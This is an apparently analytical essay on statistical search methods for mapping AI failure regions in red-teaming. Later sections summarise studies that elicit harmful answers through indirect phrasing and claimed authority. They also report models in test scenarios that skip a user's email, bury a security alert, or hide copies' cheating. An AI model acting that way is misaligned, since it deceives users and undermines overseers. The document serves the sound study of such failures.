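With ε = 0.05 and m = 3, the value that Gotovos and colleagues used in their experiments, A's interval runs from 0.73 to 1.03, so the algorithm classifies A as a failure without testing it. B's interval runs from 0.15 to 1.05 and C's from 0.20 to 0.80, so both stay undecided. B's ambiguity is 0.35 and C's is 0.30, so the algorithm tests B.

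If each interval is used without intersecting it with earlier ones, the ambiguity equals mσ − |μ − t|, which is the straddle rule when m = 1.96. Gotovos and colleagues therefore expected choosing tests by ambiguity to perform about as well as the straddle rule. It did, on internet response times from 1,568 servers and on algae levels in Lake Zurich, and both methods clearly beat testing wherever the variance was highest.

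The tolerance ε allows the algorithm to finish. Suppose C's true score is 0.50 and its predicted mean stays there. With no tolerance, its interval would always include the threshold. With ε at 0.05, the algorithm can classify C once its standard deviation falls to about 0.017. If each score has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, that takes about 35 direct tests of C. With pass-or-fail verdicts, it takes about 875. Tests of similar problems would reduce these numbers, but a boundary search can still use many tests on a few borderline inputs, much as EI can near the peak.

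The algorithm can be extended to choose tests in batches, which is useful for red-teaming because language models can answer many prompts at once. Taking the 30 inputs with the highest straddle scores wastes tests, because those inputs tend to be near-duplicates. Gotovos and colleagues instead updated the variances after each choice within the batch, which is possible because the variances don't depend on the test results. This version did only slightly worse than choosing one test at a time.

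An extended version of the LSE algorithm allows the threshold to be a fraction of the unknown maximum, such as "at least three-quarters as bad as the worst failure". The search then has to estimate the maximum as well as the boundary. A straddle search that used its current best guess of the maximum got permanently stuck on a wrong guess, but the extended LSE algorithm did not get stuck.

### What the guarantee says

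Gotovos and colleagues proved that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, every input that the finished map misclassifies has a true score within ε of the threshold. The user chooses both δ and ε. The proof also limits the number of tests. For the squared-exponential kernel with d input dimensions, the algorithm stops by the first T at which

T/(log T)^(d+2) ≥ C/ε²

where this C is a constant that depends on the pool, the kernel's settings and δ. Halving the tolerance thus takes somewhat more than four times as many tests. The logarithm does the damage in high dimensions. At T = 1,000, the divisor (log T)^(d+2) is about 2,300 for two inputs and about 3 × 10¹⁸ for 20, so the bound offers nothing practical for a long text embedding. Ngo, Phan Trong and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional Level Set Estimation with Trust Regions and Double Acquisition Functions*, propose a method for such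 spaces.

The guarantee limits errors in score but not errors in the estimated extent of failure. If 10% of pupils' questions have scores between 0.45 and 0.55, a map with ε = 0.05 could misclassify all the failures among them and still meet the guarantee. The estimated extent could then be wrong by up to ten percentage points. In *Local Acquisition Function for Active Level Set Estimation*, Kokubun, Matsui and colleagues describe a related case that is hard for the usual rules, where the threshold is high and many of the inputs above it exceed it only slightly.

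The proof also assumes that the function is a random draw from a Gaussian process with a known kernel. In practice the kernel is fitted, and the model can be overconfident, as in an example from Bingham, Ranjan and Welch (2016), *Design of Computer Experiments for Optimization, Estimation of Function Contours*, which used EI to look for the best site for a tidal turbine. After 20 simulations, the model predicted 123.5 megawatts at one site, with a standard deviation of 5.67. The simulation gave 159.7, more than six standard deviations higher. The model was overconfident because the first 20 sites were in areas where power varied little. If the aim had been to map all sites above 150 megawatts, LSE with m = 3 would have classified this site as below the threshold and never tested it.

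A language model that answers most questions correctly could mislead a search in the same way, so it would be prudent to test a few inputs that the algorithm has already classified.

### A random multiplier

The multiplier m balances boundary against exploration. At 1.96 the search picks C over B by a margin of 0.002, and at anything above 2 it picks B. The LSE proof requires

m = √(2 log(|D|π²n²/(6δ)))

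where |D| is the size of the pool and n the number of the current test. For a pool of a million prompts and δ = 0.05, m is about 7.3 by the hundredth test. Such wide intervals leave most inputs undecided for a long time. Gotovos and colleagues call their bound fairly conservative, which is why they used 3 in practice, but the proof doesn't cover that choice.

The 2024 randomised straddle algorithm avoids the dilemma by drawing a new multiplier, m, before every test. It draws m² from a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, so the chance that m exceeds a value v is exp(−v²/2). Half the values of m are below 1.18, about 15% exceed 1.96 and about 1% exceed 3. Most tests therefore go close to the estimated boundary, and an occasional large m sends one to a less explored area. Between B and C, the search would pick C about 86% of the time.

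The guarantee for this version concerns the misclassification loss. If the map puts an input on the wrong side of the threshold, the loss is the distance between the input's true score and the threshold; otherwise it is zero. Averaged over the random draws, an input's straddle score (with negative scores counted as zero) is always at least as large as its expected loss. The two figures are 0.095 and 0.023 for B, and 0.125 and 0.040 for C. Because the search always tests the input with the highest straddle score, the scores of the tested inputs limit the expected loss everywhere else. Those scores must fall on average as the Gaussian process learns, so the expected loss falls too.

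The bound shrinks roughly as √(γ/n), where γ is the most information that n tests could give about the function. For smooth kernels in a few dimensions, γ grows slowly, so the bound approaches zero. The multiplier needs no tuning and doesn't grow with the pool or the number of tests. But the guarantee is weaker than LSE's in one respect, because it limits only the average loss over all the functions possible under the Gaussian process, while LSE's covers every input at once with a stated probability. Both guarantees depend on having the right Gaussian process.

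### Expected improvement with a different aim

A red team interested in boundaries can still use expected improvement if it changes what counts as improvement. EI averages over the results a test might have, and it neglects B and C because the quantity it averages is the gain over the incumbent. Bingham and colleagues define improvement separately for each purpose and then average it in the usual way.

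For a boundary, they describe a definition that Ranjan, Bingham and Michailidis proposed in 2008. In the present notation it is

I = α²σ² − min{(f(x) − t)², α²σ²}

where α is a positive constant, for example 1.96. The incumbent has gone and the threshold has taken its place. A result counts as an improvement if it lies within α standard deviations of the threshold, and it counts for most if it lands exactly on it. To average this over the Gaussian process's prediction, let w = (μ − t)/σ, u₁ = −w − α and u₂ = −w + α. Then

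E[I] = σ²{(α² − 1 − w²)[Φ(u₂) − Φ(u₁)] + u₂φ(u₂) − u₁φ(u₁) + 2w[φ(u₂) − φ(u₁)]}

With α = 1.96, A scores practically zero, B 0.059 and C 0.029. This version of EI agrees with the straddle rule about A, but it scores B about twice as high as C because the factor σ² at the front gives uncertainty more weight than the straddle rule does.

Bingham and colleagues applied the rule to simulations of Mexico's Colima volcano to find which eruption volumes and friction angles would send a flow one metre deep through a critical location. After 32 simulations, the rule selected a point close to the predicted one-metre contour where the prediction was still uncertain. They also extended the definition to several thresholds at once, which would suit a red team that grades failures as moderate or severe.

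Engineers who study the reliability of structures and machines developed a similar rule because they needed to estimate failure probabilities. They usually found the single most probable point of failure and approximated the boundary there with a straight line or simple curve. In *Multimodal Reliability Assessment for Complex Engineering Applications using Efficient Global Optimization*, Bichon, Eldred and colleagues (2007) pointed out that a complex system may have several likely failure points and a boundary too irregular for such approximations. They adapted EI to find many points along the boundary, then estimated the failure probability by sampling the fitted Gaussian process instead of the simulator. For the homework helper, the same procedure would use the map of the boundary to estimate the extent of failure, weighting inputs by how often pupils ask such questions.

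Their approach became known as efficient global reliability analysis, after *Efficient Global Reliability Analysis for Nonlinear Implicit Performance Functions* (2008). Its acquisition function, the expected feasibility function, uses the plain distance from the threshold instead of the squared distance:

I = 2σ − min{|f(x) − t|, 2σ}

Its expected value is almost zero for A, 0.161 for B and 0.122 for C. B still scores highest, but by a smaller margin, because the score now grows in proportion to σ instead of σ².

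Ravishankar, Llorente and Djurić (2025) extended EI to level-set estimation in *Improvement-Based Acquisition Functions for Level Set Estimation*, calling the new rule EI-LSE, and introduced a counterpart for the probability of improvement. They proved guarantees on the misclassification rate and compared both rules with other level-set methods on synthetic and real data.

The 2007–08 rules measure "improvement" only in a loose sense. They give the most credit to a result exactly at the threshold, even though that result leaves the tested input as hard to classify as before. The benefit comes from what can be learned about other inputs, which neither formula includes. The straddle rule and LSE also leave them out, because they score each input by its own mean and standard deviation. C's score would be the same whether one pupil in a million or one in ten asked such a question.

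## How can a search value the whole failure region?

A search can account for what a test would reveal about other inputs by looking one step ahead. For each candidate test, it works out how the Gaussian process's predictions for every input in the pool would change if the score came out high, low or in between. The candidate's value is the average improvement in the whole map across those possible scores. A borderline problem that resembles many others is therefore worth more than an equally borderline one that resembles none.

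### One test, ten problems

Suppose candidate B, the cluttered word problem, has nine untested neighbours, perhaps the same problem with different names and numbers. The Gaussian process predicts a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.15 for each of the ten, so each has a 75% chance of reaching the threshold of 0.5. Each neighbour's score has a correlation of 0.9 with B's, and there is no noise.

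If the search tests B and gets a score of y, each neighbour's prediction becomes

new mean = 0.60 + 0.9 × (y − 0.60)

new standard deviation = 0.15 × √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.065

Testing B reduces each neighbour's standard deviation to 0.065, whatever B scores. If B scores 0.70, each neighbour's mean rises to 0.69 and its chance of being a failure to 99.8%. If B scores 0.40, the mean drops to 0.42 and the chance to 11%. Either result gives a lot of information about nine problems on which the target model has never been tested.

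### Stepwise uncertainty reduction

Stepwise uncertainty reduction (SUR) is a family of rules that choose the test expected to leave the least uncertainty about some quantity. Bect and colleagues derived SUR rules for failure probabilities in their 2010 paper. Write q(x) for the chance that x is a failure under the Gaussian process. (The SUR literature usually calls this chance p(x), which here already stands for the input weighting.) The uncertainty about a single input is q(1 − q), the variance of a yes-or-no quantity. It is 0.25 when q is one half and zero when the answer is certain. The uncertainty of the whole map is the weighted total:

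H = ∫ q(x)(1 − q(x)) p(x) dx

For every candidate, the search calculates the value of H to expect after the test, and it runs the test with the lowest.

If each problem in the example has a weight of 1, B and its nine neighbours contribute 10 × 0.189 = 1.89 to H. Testing B removes its own share and cuts each neighbour's to 0.079 on average, which leaves 0.71, so the test removes about 1.17. Testing A, the near-certain failure close to the known peak, removes practically nothing, even if A also has nine neighbours, because q is almost 1 for all of them. Candidate C, whose predicted mean is exactly at the threshold, has no neighbours, and testing it removes 0.25. SUR therefore ranks B far ahead of C, whereas the straddle rule ranked C just ahead of B. C would match B under SUR only if pupils asked it nearly five times as often as each of the ten cluttered problems.

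H also limits the error in the estimated extent. The best estimate of the extent is ∫ q(x) p(x) dx, the average chance of failure. Ideally, the search would choose the test that minimises the expected squared error of this estimate, but Bect and colleagues found no formula for that. They proved instead that the expected squared error is never more than

(∫ √(q(x)(1 − q(x))) p(x) dx)²

which in turn is never more than H, provided the weights add up to 1. Either bound can guide the search. The guarantee is loose, because a typical error of at most one percentage point would require H to fall to 0.0001. Overestimates in one area and underestimates in another partly cancel, so the real error is usually smaller.

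SUR performed well on a standard problem from structural engineering, a system with two random inputs, four failure modes and a failure probability of about 0.4%. Each search began with 10 tests and then chose from a pool of 30,000 inputs. Bect and colleagues counted the further tests needed before the estimate stayed within a given distance of the pool's true failure rate, averaged over 100 runs:

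| Rule | Within 10% | Within 3% | Within 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUR, tighter bound | 16.4 | 25.7 | 35.5 |
| SUR, using H | 17.2 | 26.5 | 35.2 |
| Ranjan's boundary rule, best settings | 17.0 | 27.1 | 36.8 |
| Expected feasibility | 18.9 | 28.3 | 37.7 |
| Highest chance of misclassification | 21.0 | 29.2 | 36.4 |

Random sampling would need about 25,000 tests for a 10% error, so all five rules save a lot of testing. The differences among them are small, with SUR saving up to five tests early on and about one or two by the end. This was also an easy case for a Gaussian process, with two inputs and no noise. The pool is a random sample whose failure rate is typically about 9% away from the true one, so an estimate within 1% of the pool's rate is typically still about 9% off. A larger pool would reduce that error without more tests, though each choice would take more computing.

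### Does the map become correct in the end?

In the 2016 supermartingale paper that also settled when EI converges, Bect and colleagues proved that a search using H eventually maps the failure region correctly. With probability one, H shrinks to zero as the tests continue, and so does the weighted share of inputs misclassified when every input with q of at least one half is labeled a failure. The estimated extent therefore converges too. This was the first such proof for Gaussian process searches aimed at excursion sets.

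The argument has two steps. First, a test can never increase H on average. Some results make the map less certain, but results that make it more certain at least offset them on average. Second, while any uncertainty remains, some test is expected to reduce H. If an input still has a positive standard deviation, its score is correlated with the scores in a small patch around it, so testing that input should reduce H on average.

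As in the proof for EI, the failure score must be a random draw from the Gaussian process used in the search, so the kernel must be known in advance. The theorem allows noise if it is normal with a known variance. It does not cover a red team that fits its kernel during the search, or one whose target model changes its answer abruptly after a one-word edit.

Even where the theorem applies, it gives no rate of convergence. Like the EI result, it gives no reason to prefer the rule to a fixed sequence of tests that fills the space. The guarantee also concerns a weighted average, so a failure that one pupil in a million would trigger adds almost nothing to H, and the map can be wrong about it for a very long time. If such a failure would be catastrophic, the weighting should reflect its importance as well as its frequency.

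In *Consistency of some sequential experimental design strategies for excursion set estimation*, Stange and Ginsbourger (2023) extended the result to functions with several outputs measured at once. This would cover a red team that counts an answer as a failure only if one score marks it as wrong and another as confident. The formula for H stays the same, with q as the chance that both scores reach their thresholds.

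### Growing the set of confirmed failures

SUR gives as much credit for learning that ten problems are safe as for learning that they fail. Robust Maximum Improvement for Level-set Estimation (RMILE), the 2018 rule of Zanette and colleagues, gives credit only for additions to the set that the search can confidently call failures. An input belongs to this set if

μ(x) − 1.96σ(x) > t

which means that its chance of being a failure is above 97.5%. RMILE tests the candidate that is expected to enlarge the set the most.

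The search can calculate this growth without simulating any results. If it tests x⁺, the chance that another input x will be in the confident set afterwards is

Φ( (√(σ²(x⁺) + s²) / |c|) × (μ(x) − 1.96σ⁺(x) − t) )

Here c is the covariance between the two scores, s is the standard deviation of the noise, and σ⁺(x) is the standard deviation of x's score after the test. The expected growth is the sum of these chances over the pool minus the current size of the set.

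None of the ten cluttered problems is in the confident set yet, because 0.60 − 1.96 × 0.15 is 0.31, which is below 0.50. For a neighbour of B, c is 0.9 × 0.15² = 0.02025, so the formula gives its chance of joining the set as Φ(7.41 × (0.60 − 0.128 − 0.50)) = Φ(−0.21), or about 42%. B joins if it scores above 0.5, which has a 75% chance. The set is therefore expected to grow by 9 × 0.42 + 0.75, or about 4.5 problems.

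The neighbours share the same prediction, so either all of them enter the set or none do. If B scores above about 0.63 (a 42% chance), all ten problems enter. If B scores between 0.50 and 0.63 (33%), only B enters, and otherwise nothing does (25%). A and its neighbours are already in the set, so testing A adds almost nothing.

| | EI | Straddle score | Uncertainty removed (SUR) | Expected growth (RMILE) |
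|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, with nine neighbours | 0.0115 | −0.282 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| B, with nine neighbours | 0.0013 | 0.194 | 1.17 | 4.5 |
| B, alone | 0.0013 | 0.194 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| C, alone | 0.0000007 | 0.196 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Without neighbours, SUR prefers C because its status is more doubtful, while RMILE prefers B because it is more likely to fail.

Most of B's value comes from the assumed correlation. If the correlation were 0.5 instead of 0.9, B's expected growth would be about 0.9 problems, hardly more than B is worth alone. A kernel that overstates how similar two prompts are will make a test look far more informative than it is and add untested prompts to the confident set based on their neighbours' results.

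### The stalling problem

A search that considers only the expected growth of the confident set can get stuck. Suppose the homework helper's prior had a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Every problem would begin in the confident set, since 0.9 − 1.96 × 0.1 is about 0.70. No test could add to the set, but a low score could remove problems from it. The search would therefore favour tests without that risk, such as repeating a problem that has already scored high, and would not correct the mistaken prior.

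Zanette and colleagues prevent this by giving every candidate a minimum value in proportion to its uncertainty. The full rule is

value(x⁺) = max{expected size after the test − current size, γσ(x⁺)}

where γ is a small positive number. (They count the current size with a very slightly lower threshold, t − ε, mainly to simplify the proof.) In the stalled search, the first term is zero or negative everywhere, so the second term takes over and the search moves to the most uncertain input.

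This term also guarantees that, on a finite pool, a search that never stops will test every input infinitely often. Repeated tests of one input drive its standard deviation, and so its value, towards zero, while a neglected input always keeps a value of at least γσ. The proof doesn't require the Gaussian process to be right, which makes it more robust than the theorem for SUR. As with EI, though, the guarantee helps little when the budget covers only a small part of the pool.

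Zanette and colleagues tested RMILE with and without the term on Himmelblau's function, a standard test surface with several peaks, using a 30 × 30 grid and 25 runs. The version with the term did better when the noise was small, and its advantage was larger when the noise had a standard deviation of 30 but the search was set to assume 3. Raising γ and ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻² barely changed performance.

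They then compared RMILE with the straddle rule and LSE, again over 25 runs each, on a wavy function with 1,800 grid points and on Himmelblau's function with 2,500. They measured success by the F1 score, which combines the share of claimed members that are correct with the share of true members found. RMILE scored higher than the other two on both functions. But all three methods had to use RMILE's strict 97.5% standard for the final map, which suits a rule that concentrates its tests until confidence is high. The straddle rule and LSE spread their tests more widely, and they might have scored better with a map that treated both kinds of error equally.

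The other two experiments used simulators. One looked for the sensor precision that an aircraft collision-avoidance system needs, and each test averaged 500 simulated encounters. The other looked for the precision that cars need to avoid hard braking, and was limited to 20 tests. RMILE placed its tests close together in the promising area and could identify more of it with confidence. Both searches started from a supplied seed point, and a first member of the set was fairly easy to find on the two artificial functions.

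A red team is in much the same position if it already has a failure and wants to know how far it extends, but not if it has no failures or suspects there are several unrelated kinds. RMILE expands the known region before it explores distant areas, so a search that started among the cluttered problems might reach the impossible premises late or not at all.

Pass-or-fail verdicts cause a further difficulty because they are noisy. If the failure score is the chance of a wrong answer and the homework helper gets B wrong 60% of the time, one verdict has a noise level of about 0.49. No single verdict on B could then bring any of the ten problems into the confident set, so the set's expected growth is practically zero. If that is true everywhere, the tiny γσ term determines every choice, and RMILE reduces to testing wherever uncertainty is highest. SUR still measures a reduction of about 0.07 in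 H. Asking B 30 times and averaging the verdicts restores an expected growth of about 2.4 problems, but it uses 30 runs of the target model.

RMILE can also account for severity. Zanette and colleagues suggest adding up the expected growth for several thresholds, so that an input above all of them counts several times. With thresholds of 0.5 and 0.85, A would be worth testing again, because it is not yet clear that A reaches 0.85. They also show that if the sum covers every possible threshold (with ε set to zero), the rule reduces the total standard deviation across the pool and gives failures no special attention.

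### Which error should a red team fear?

A map can label a safe input as a failure (a false positive) or a failure as safe (a false negative). Zanette and colleagues show that if the penalty is δ for a false positive and 1 − δ for a false negative, the best policy is to include an input only when its chance of being a failure exceeds δ. With δ at 97.5%, the penalty for a false positive is 39 times the penalty for a false negative.

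Even so strict a standard applies to each input separately. If ten problems each have a 97.5% chance of failing, and their scores are independent, there is only a 78% chance that all ten are failures. Conservative estimates set a standard for the set as a whole. They choose the largest set that has at least, say, a 95% chance of containing no false positive at all. Azzimonti, Ginsbourger and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Design of Experiments for Conservative Estimation of Excursion Sets*, find it by raising the cut-off on q until the whole set meets that requirement. Here are three cut-offs for a function of one input after ten tests, with errors as shares of the input space:

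| Cut-off on q | False positives | False negatives | Chance that the set contains no false positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3.5% | 6.1% | 7% |
| 0.95 | 0.06% | 16.8% | 87% |
| 0.987 (conservative estimate) | 0.01% | 18.7% | 95% |

The conservative estimate almost eliminates false positives but triples the false negatives. Azzimonti and colleagues therefore use a form of SUR that chooses each new test to reduce the expected false negatives, which makes the conservative estimate as large as the evidence allows.

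They applied this to a storage facility for plutonium. The inputs were the density of the material and the thickness of the water around it, and a configuration counted as safe if its neutron multiplication factor was at most 0.92. An uncontrolled chain reaction begins at 1.0. After 75 simulations, the median share of safe configurations that the map did not mark as safe was 27% lower with this method than with a rule that reduced uncertainty everywhere. With a SUR rule that used the ordinary cut-off of one half, it was 12% lower.

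That study maps the safe configurations, so a false positive is a dangerous configuration marked safe, which is the error to avoid. Red-teaming usually maps the failure region instead, where the same method would guard against marking a safe prompt as dangerous but would leave many real failures off the list.

For most safety testing, a cut-off of 97.5% is too high, because a missed failure is worse than a false alarm. The team can usually correct a false alarm easily by running the suspect prompt, but a missed failure may reach users. If a missed failure is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the best cut-off on q is 1/21, or about 5%. The map would then flag A, B and C as possible failures, whereas at 97.5% it would flag only A. *CRPS-Based Targeted Sequential Design with Application in Chemical Space* (Friedli, Gautier and colleagues, 2025) likewise suggests a cut-off below one half when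 catching every member of the set matters most.

Caution about false alarms is sometimes right. A team that will block every prompt in the region could refuse legitimate homework questions, and a team that publishes a claim about a rival's model will want every failure it lists to be real.

The conservative method can be reversed without new mathematics. Azzimonti and colleagues note that the complement of a conservative safe set is a confidence region for the dangerous inputs. If there is a 95% chance that the cleared set contains no failures, there is a 95% chance that everything outside it contains every failure. RMILE can be reversed in the same way, by growing the set for which μ + 1.96σ is below the threshold. The expected growth from testing B then falls from 4.5 to about 0.7 problems. Testing a group of ten with a predicted mean of 0.40 instead of 0.60 would give an expected growth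 of 4.5 problems.

Reversal therefore changes which tests the search runs, as well as how it labels the results. The search uses many of its tests to confirm that probably safe inputs are safe, and it finds fewer failures. It also needs enough tests to show that a useful share of the input space is safe. Azzimonti and colleagues found that, on random functions with five inputs, the conservative set was still tiny after 120 chosen tests, and the expected volume it missed was about a thousand times its own. A reversed map based on such a set would mark almost every input as one that might fail. That may reflect the evidence accurately, but it wouldn't show developers where to look.

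The confidence level also depends on the Gaussian process. Azzimonti and colleagues warn that if the model is unreliable, a conservative estimate may not actually be conservative. They recommend comparing several confidence levels, such as 95%, 99% and 99.5%.

Friedli and colleagues propose a rule for choosing tests that adds up the uncertainty q(1 − q) over every threshold from t upwards. The rule is based on a measure of prediction error that penalizes a missed member of the set more than an equally large false alarm. The rule also takes into account how severe a failure is. In the version that scores each input separately, B gets 0.065, while A and C get 0.028 each. A gets its score because its severity is still uncertain, even though its status as a failure is not. They tested the approach on molecules described by which chemical features were present or absent, so a Gaussian process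 can handle inputs that, like text, are not naturally points in a continuous space.

### What looking ahead costs

EI takes little computing time because each candidate's score needs only its own mean and standard deviation. With m inputs in the pool and n tests so far, the time needed for the predictions is roughly proportional to mn². A direct SUR calculation repeats the predictions for the whole pool once for every candidate, which multiplies the work by m. It must also average over the possible results of each test, which Bect and colleagues represent with 12 values. With their pool of 30,000 inputs, choosing one test would require calculating about 11 billion updated chances of failure.

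They reduce this number by considering only the inputs whose classification is most doubtful. Keeping 500 of the 30,000 brings it down to 3 million, which an ordinary computer can handle in about a second. Keeping only 10 slowed the early phase, from 17.2 tests to 21.4 for the rule that uses H, but made no difference by the time the estimate was within 1%. The shortcut relies on the Gaussian process to identify the doubtful inputs, so an input that the model has confidently misclassified will be among the first to be dropped.

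RMILE's formula removes the need to average over results, but computing it still involves every pair of inputs. Zanette and colleagues suggest storing the covariances between all pairs and updating them after each test. This is easy for a grid of 2,500 points. For a million prompts, a table of these covariances would fill about 8 terabytes, so a red team would have to work with a smaller sample of them.

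*Fast parallel kriging-based stepwise uncertainty reduction* (2014) describes SUR as hard to use in practice for this reason and because it originally chose only one test at a time. The paper introduces versions that choose several tests together, building on the faster calculations in *Fast kriging-based stepwise uncertainty reduction*. Azzimonti and colleagues used free software called KrigInv to choose their nuclear simulations in batches of three.

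Whether SUR's extra computing is worthwhile depends on how much time and effort each test takes. If a test needs a long conversation with a large model and an expert to judge it, saving even a few tests justifies a second of calculation for each one. If a test is one short prompt with an automatic check, the target model may answer hundreds of them in the time SUR takes to choose the best one from a large pool. A boundary rule that needs less computing would then probably map the region sooner.

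## Do AI failures form regions, and do searches for the worst case miss them?

The case against EI depends on two factual claims: that AI failures fill regions large enough to be worth mapping, and that a search for the worst failure leaves much of those regions untested. If failures were isolated, a boundary search would have no boundary to find. And if a search for the worst failure tested a wide range of inputs anyway, EI would produce a reasonably good map as a by-product.

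In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) gathered evidence on both claims by mapping where three language models gave harmful answers and comparing five ways of searching for those answers.

### A map that keeps the worst case in each cell

The map is a square whose two axes run from 0 to 1. The first axis, query indirection, is 0 for a plain request and 1 for a metaphor or hypothetical scenario. The second, authority framing, is 0 for a prompt that includes no claim of authority and 1 for a prompt written as if by an administrator or expert. A language model scores each prompt on both axes. Munshi and colleagues divided each axis into 25 parts, which makes 625 cells.

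Their failure score, Alignment Deviation, is based on ratings from two judge models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The judges rate each answer from 0 to 1 in ten categories of harm, such as violence, fraud and malware, and the highest rating becomes the score. A cell counts as failing if its score is above 0.5. The ratings express how confident the judges are that an answer is harmful, so an answer can score 1.0 even if the harm is fairly minor.

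To fill the map they used MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Mouret and Clune published in 2015. It works like this:

1. Score a starting set of 100 varied prompts and put each one in its cell.
2. Pick a prompt from the map and alter it. Half the time, the alteration shifts the prompt along one of the two axes. Otherwise the search paraphrases it, swaps its names or nouns, adds a short adversarial string, combines it with another prompt, or blends two prompts in embedding space and turns the result back into text.
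3. Send the new prompt to the target model, score the answer and find the prompt's cell.
4. Keep the new prompt if its cell is empty or if it scores higher than the prompt already there. Otherwise discard it.

Each run repeated steps 2 to 4 15,000 times.

Suppose we made a map of this kind for the homework helper, with the number of irrelevant sentences on one axis and the size of the numbers on the other. A cluttered problem that scored 0.6 would fill an empty cell even if the captain problem had already scored 0.9 in another cell. Under EI, the same result would count as no improvement. MAP-Elites in effect keeps a separate incumbent for each cell. This is one of several ways to reward diversity in red-teaming.

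Munshi and colleagues also fitted a Gaussian process to the map to predict the scores of cells that the search had not reached. They did not use it to choose the tests.

### Three models, three maps

| Target model | Cells filled | Failing cells | Highest score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 | 370 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 146 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

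On Llama-3-8B, 94% of the filled cells failed. The exceptions lay mostly in thin bands at authority levels around 0.35, 0.55 and 0.80. Failures form a region here, but only because nearly everything the search tried could produce a failure.

GPT-OSS-20B's map was fragmented. Failures were common among direct requests that claimed little or moderate authority, and along the edge of the map where claimed authority was greatest, with safe cells in between. A small change in a prompt's coordinates could switch the model between safe behaviour and failure.

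GPT-5-Mini had no failing cells at the threshold of 0.5, but at 0.4 more than 70% of its filled cells would have counted as failures. Its mean score was 0.47, and no score exceeded 0.50. Munshi and colleagues describe these answers as refusals, which suggests that the judges gave harmless answers scores near the middle of the scale. If so, 0.5 is a sensible threshold, but many scores are close to it.

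Of the three maps, only GPT-OSS-20B's can really show whether failures cluster, because the other two are almost entirely failures or almost entirely successes. Munshi and colleagues define an attraction basin as a connected area of failing cells and take such areas as evidence that failures are not isolated points. But connected areas would appear on this map even if failures were scattered at random. With 64% of the filled cells failing, a failing cell with four filled neighbours would then have a 98% chance of touching another failing cell. The concentration at low indirection is better evidence of structure. Comparing the map with versions whose failing cells had been shuffled would show how much of the remaining clustering exceeds chance.

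### What a failing cell does not show

Each cell records only the worst of the prompts that landed in it. The search on Llama-3-8B ran about 15,000 prompts and filled 394 cells, an average of 38 prompts per cell. If those prompts were independent and 6% of the prompts in a cell caused failures, the cell would have a 90% chance of counting as failing. A model that usually refuses could therefore produce a map with 94% of its cells counted as failing. The map can't be used to estimate how extensive the failures are, because it doesn't record what share of the inputs in each cell fail.

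Many attempts per cell also give the judges many chances to make a mistake. If they wrongly flagged 2% of harmless answers, more than half of the cells would look like failures after 38 prompts each, even for a perfectly safe model. The judges' error rate was probably lower than that, since none of the roughly 15,000 answers in GPT-5-Mini's map scored above 0.5.

Another problem is that the axes describe how a prompt asks but not what it asks for. A request for malware and a request for medical advice can share a cell if their phrasing is equally indirect and claims equal authority. Neighbouring cells may then be red for unrelated reasons, so one connected area on the map might contain several failures that need separate repairs. One underlying weakness can also appear in distant cells.

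The coordinates also come from a language model's ratings. If it rates the same prompt 0.3 once and 0.4 another time, the prompt moves two or three cells, since each cell is only 0.04 wide. Munshi and colleagues acknowledge that two dimensions lose information and that people still need to check the judges' scores. They tested only single prompts, so the maps don't cover failures that emerge over a long conversation.

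### Where misbehaviour occurs across scenarios

In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) studied the shape of failures in a different way. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) placed 23 models in 11 invented workplace scenarios, collected 628,653 samples, and looked for "unsanctioned behaviour", meaning actions that break norms or go against what people intended. In one scenario, a user asks the model to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and the model fails to send it. In another, the model filters spam and can bury a security alert about AI.

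Some models misbehaved in only a few scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 misbehaved in 14% of runs of the chip-purchase scenario and 6% of runs of one email-assistant scenario, and never in the other nine. GPT-5 misbehaved in 30% of runs of a single scenario, where it had to point out a wrong automated decision while compiling a review, and never in the other ten. Gemini 2.5 Pro misbehaved in all eleven, at rates from 8% to 92%. So the same set of scenarios contained one small region of failure for one model and failures in every scenario for another, much as in the maps above.

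Where no failures were observed, the true failure rate may still be above zero. Opus 4.5 had only 182 runs in the scenario with the fewest runs, and no failures in 182 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.6%.

Järviniemi and colleagues also varied 12 features of each scenario independently and at random. Six were "strategic" features, such as a threat to replace the model or a conflict between its goals and the company's, which changed what the model stood to gain from misbehaving. The other six included instructions to consult people, the amount of irrelevant material and the date. Because the features varied independently, the study can show whether each one raises or lowers the failure rate within a scenario.

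The study found that some features changed the rate of misbehaviour in a consistent direction. Giving the model a goal, or making that goal conflict with the company's, increased misbehaviour in 92% of the cases where it had a clear effect. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary of the study, reports that the typical effect was a factor of about 1.5. The change was much sharper in the chip-purchase scenario, where the Claude 4.5 models almost never misbehaved unless the goals conflicted. That is close to a failure boundary along one feature. However, the behaviour counted as misbehaviour there may be innocent, because the models often asked the user for clarification instead of sending the email.

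How much of the pattern do such features capture? The study's statistical model adds up a separate effect for each one:

log-odds of misbehaviour = b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂

Here b is a baseline and each c depends on the setting of one feature. Under this formula, a conflict of goals multiplies the odds by the same amount whatever the other 11 settings are. To test the fit, Järviniemi and colleagues ran the same configurations 30 times each for a few pairs of model and scenario, which let them separate predictable variation from chance. With extra features specific to each scenario, the formula accounted for about half of the predictable variation on average. The 12 features alone often explained much less.

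The remainder must come from combinations of features or from details that the formula leaves out. For example, whether gpt-oss-120b hid cheating by copies of itself depended heavily on which transcripts it reviewed, and neither version of the formula included that. A few named features partly describe the region's shape, which helps anyone who wants to map failures, but a search limited to those features would treat a lot of real structure as noise.

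These rates don't estimate how often the models misbehave in use. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no misbehaviour in their first attempts, so they rewrote the scenarios until some appeared. They also favoured settings that they expected to cause trouble, including a conflict of goals in 75% of runs. Reasoning from some models, particularly the Claude 4.5 family, included statements that they might be in a test.

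### Equal peaks, unequal coverage

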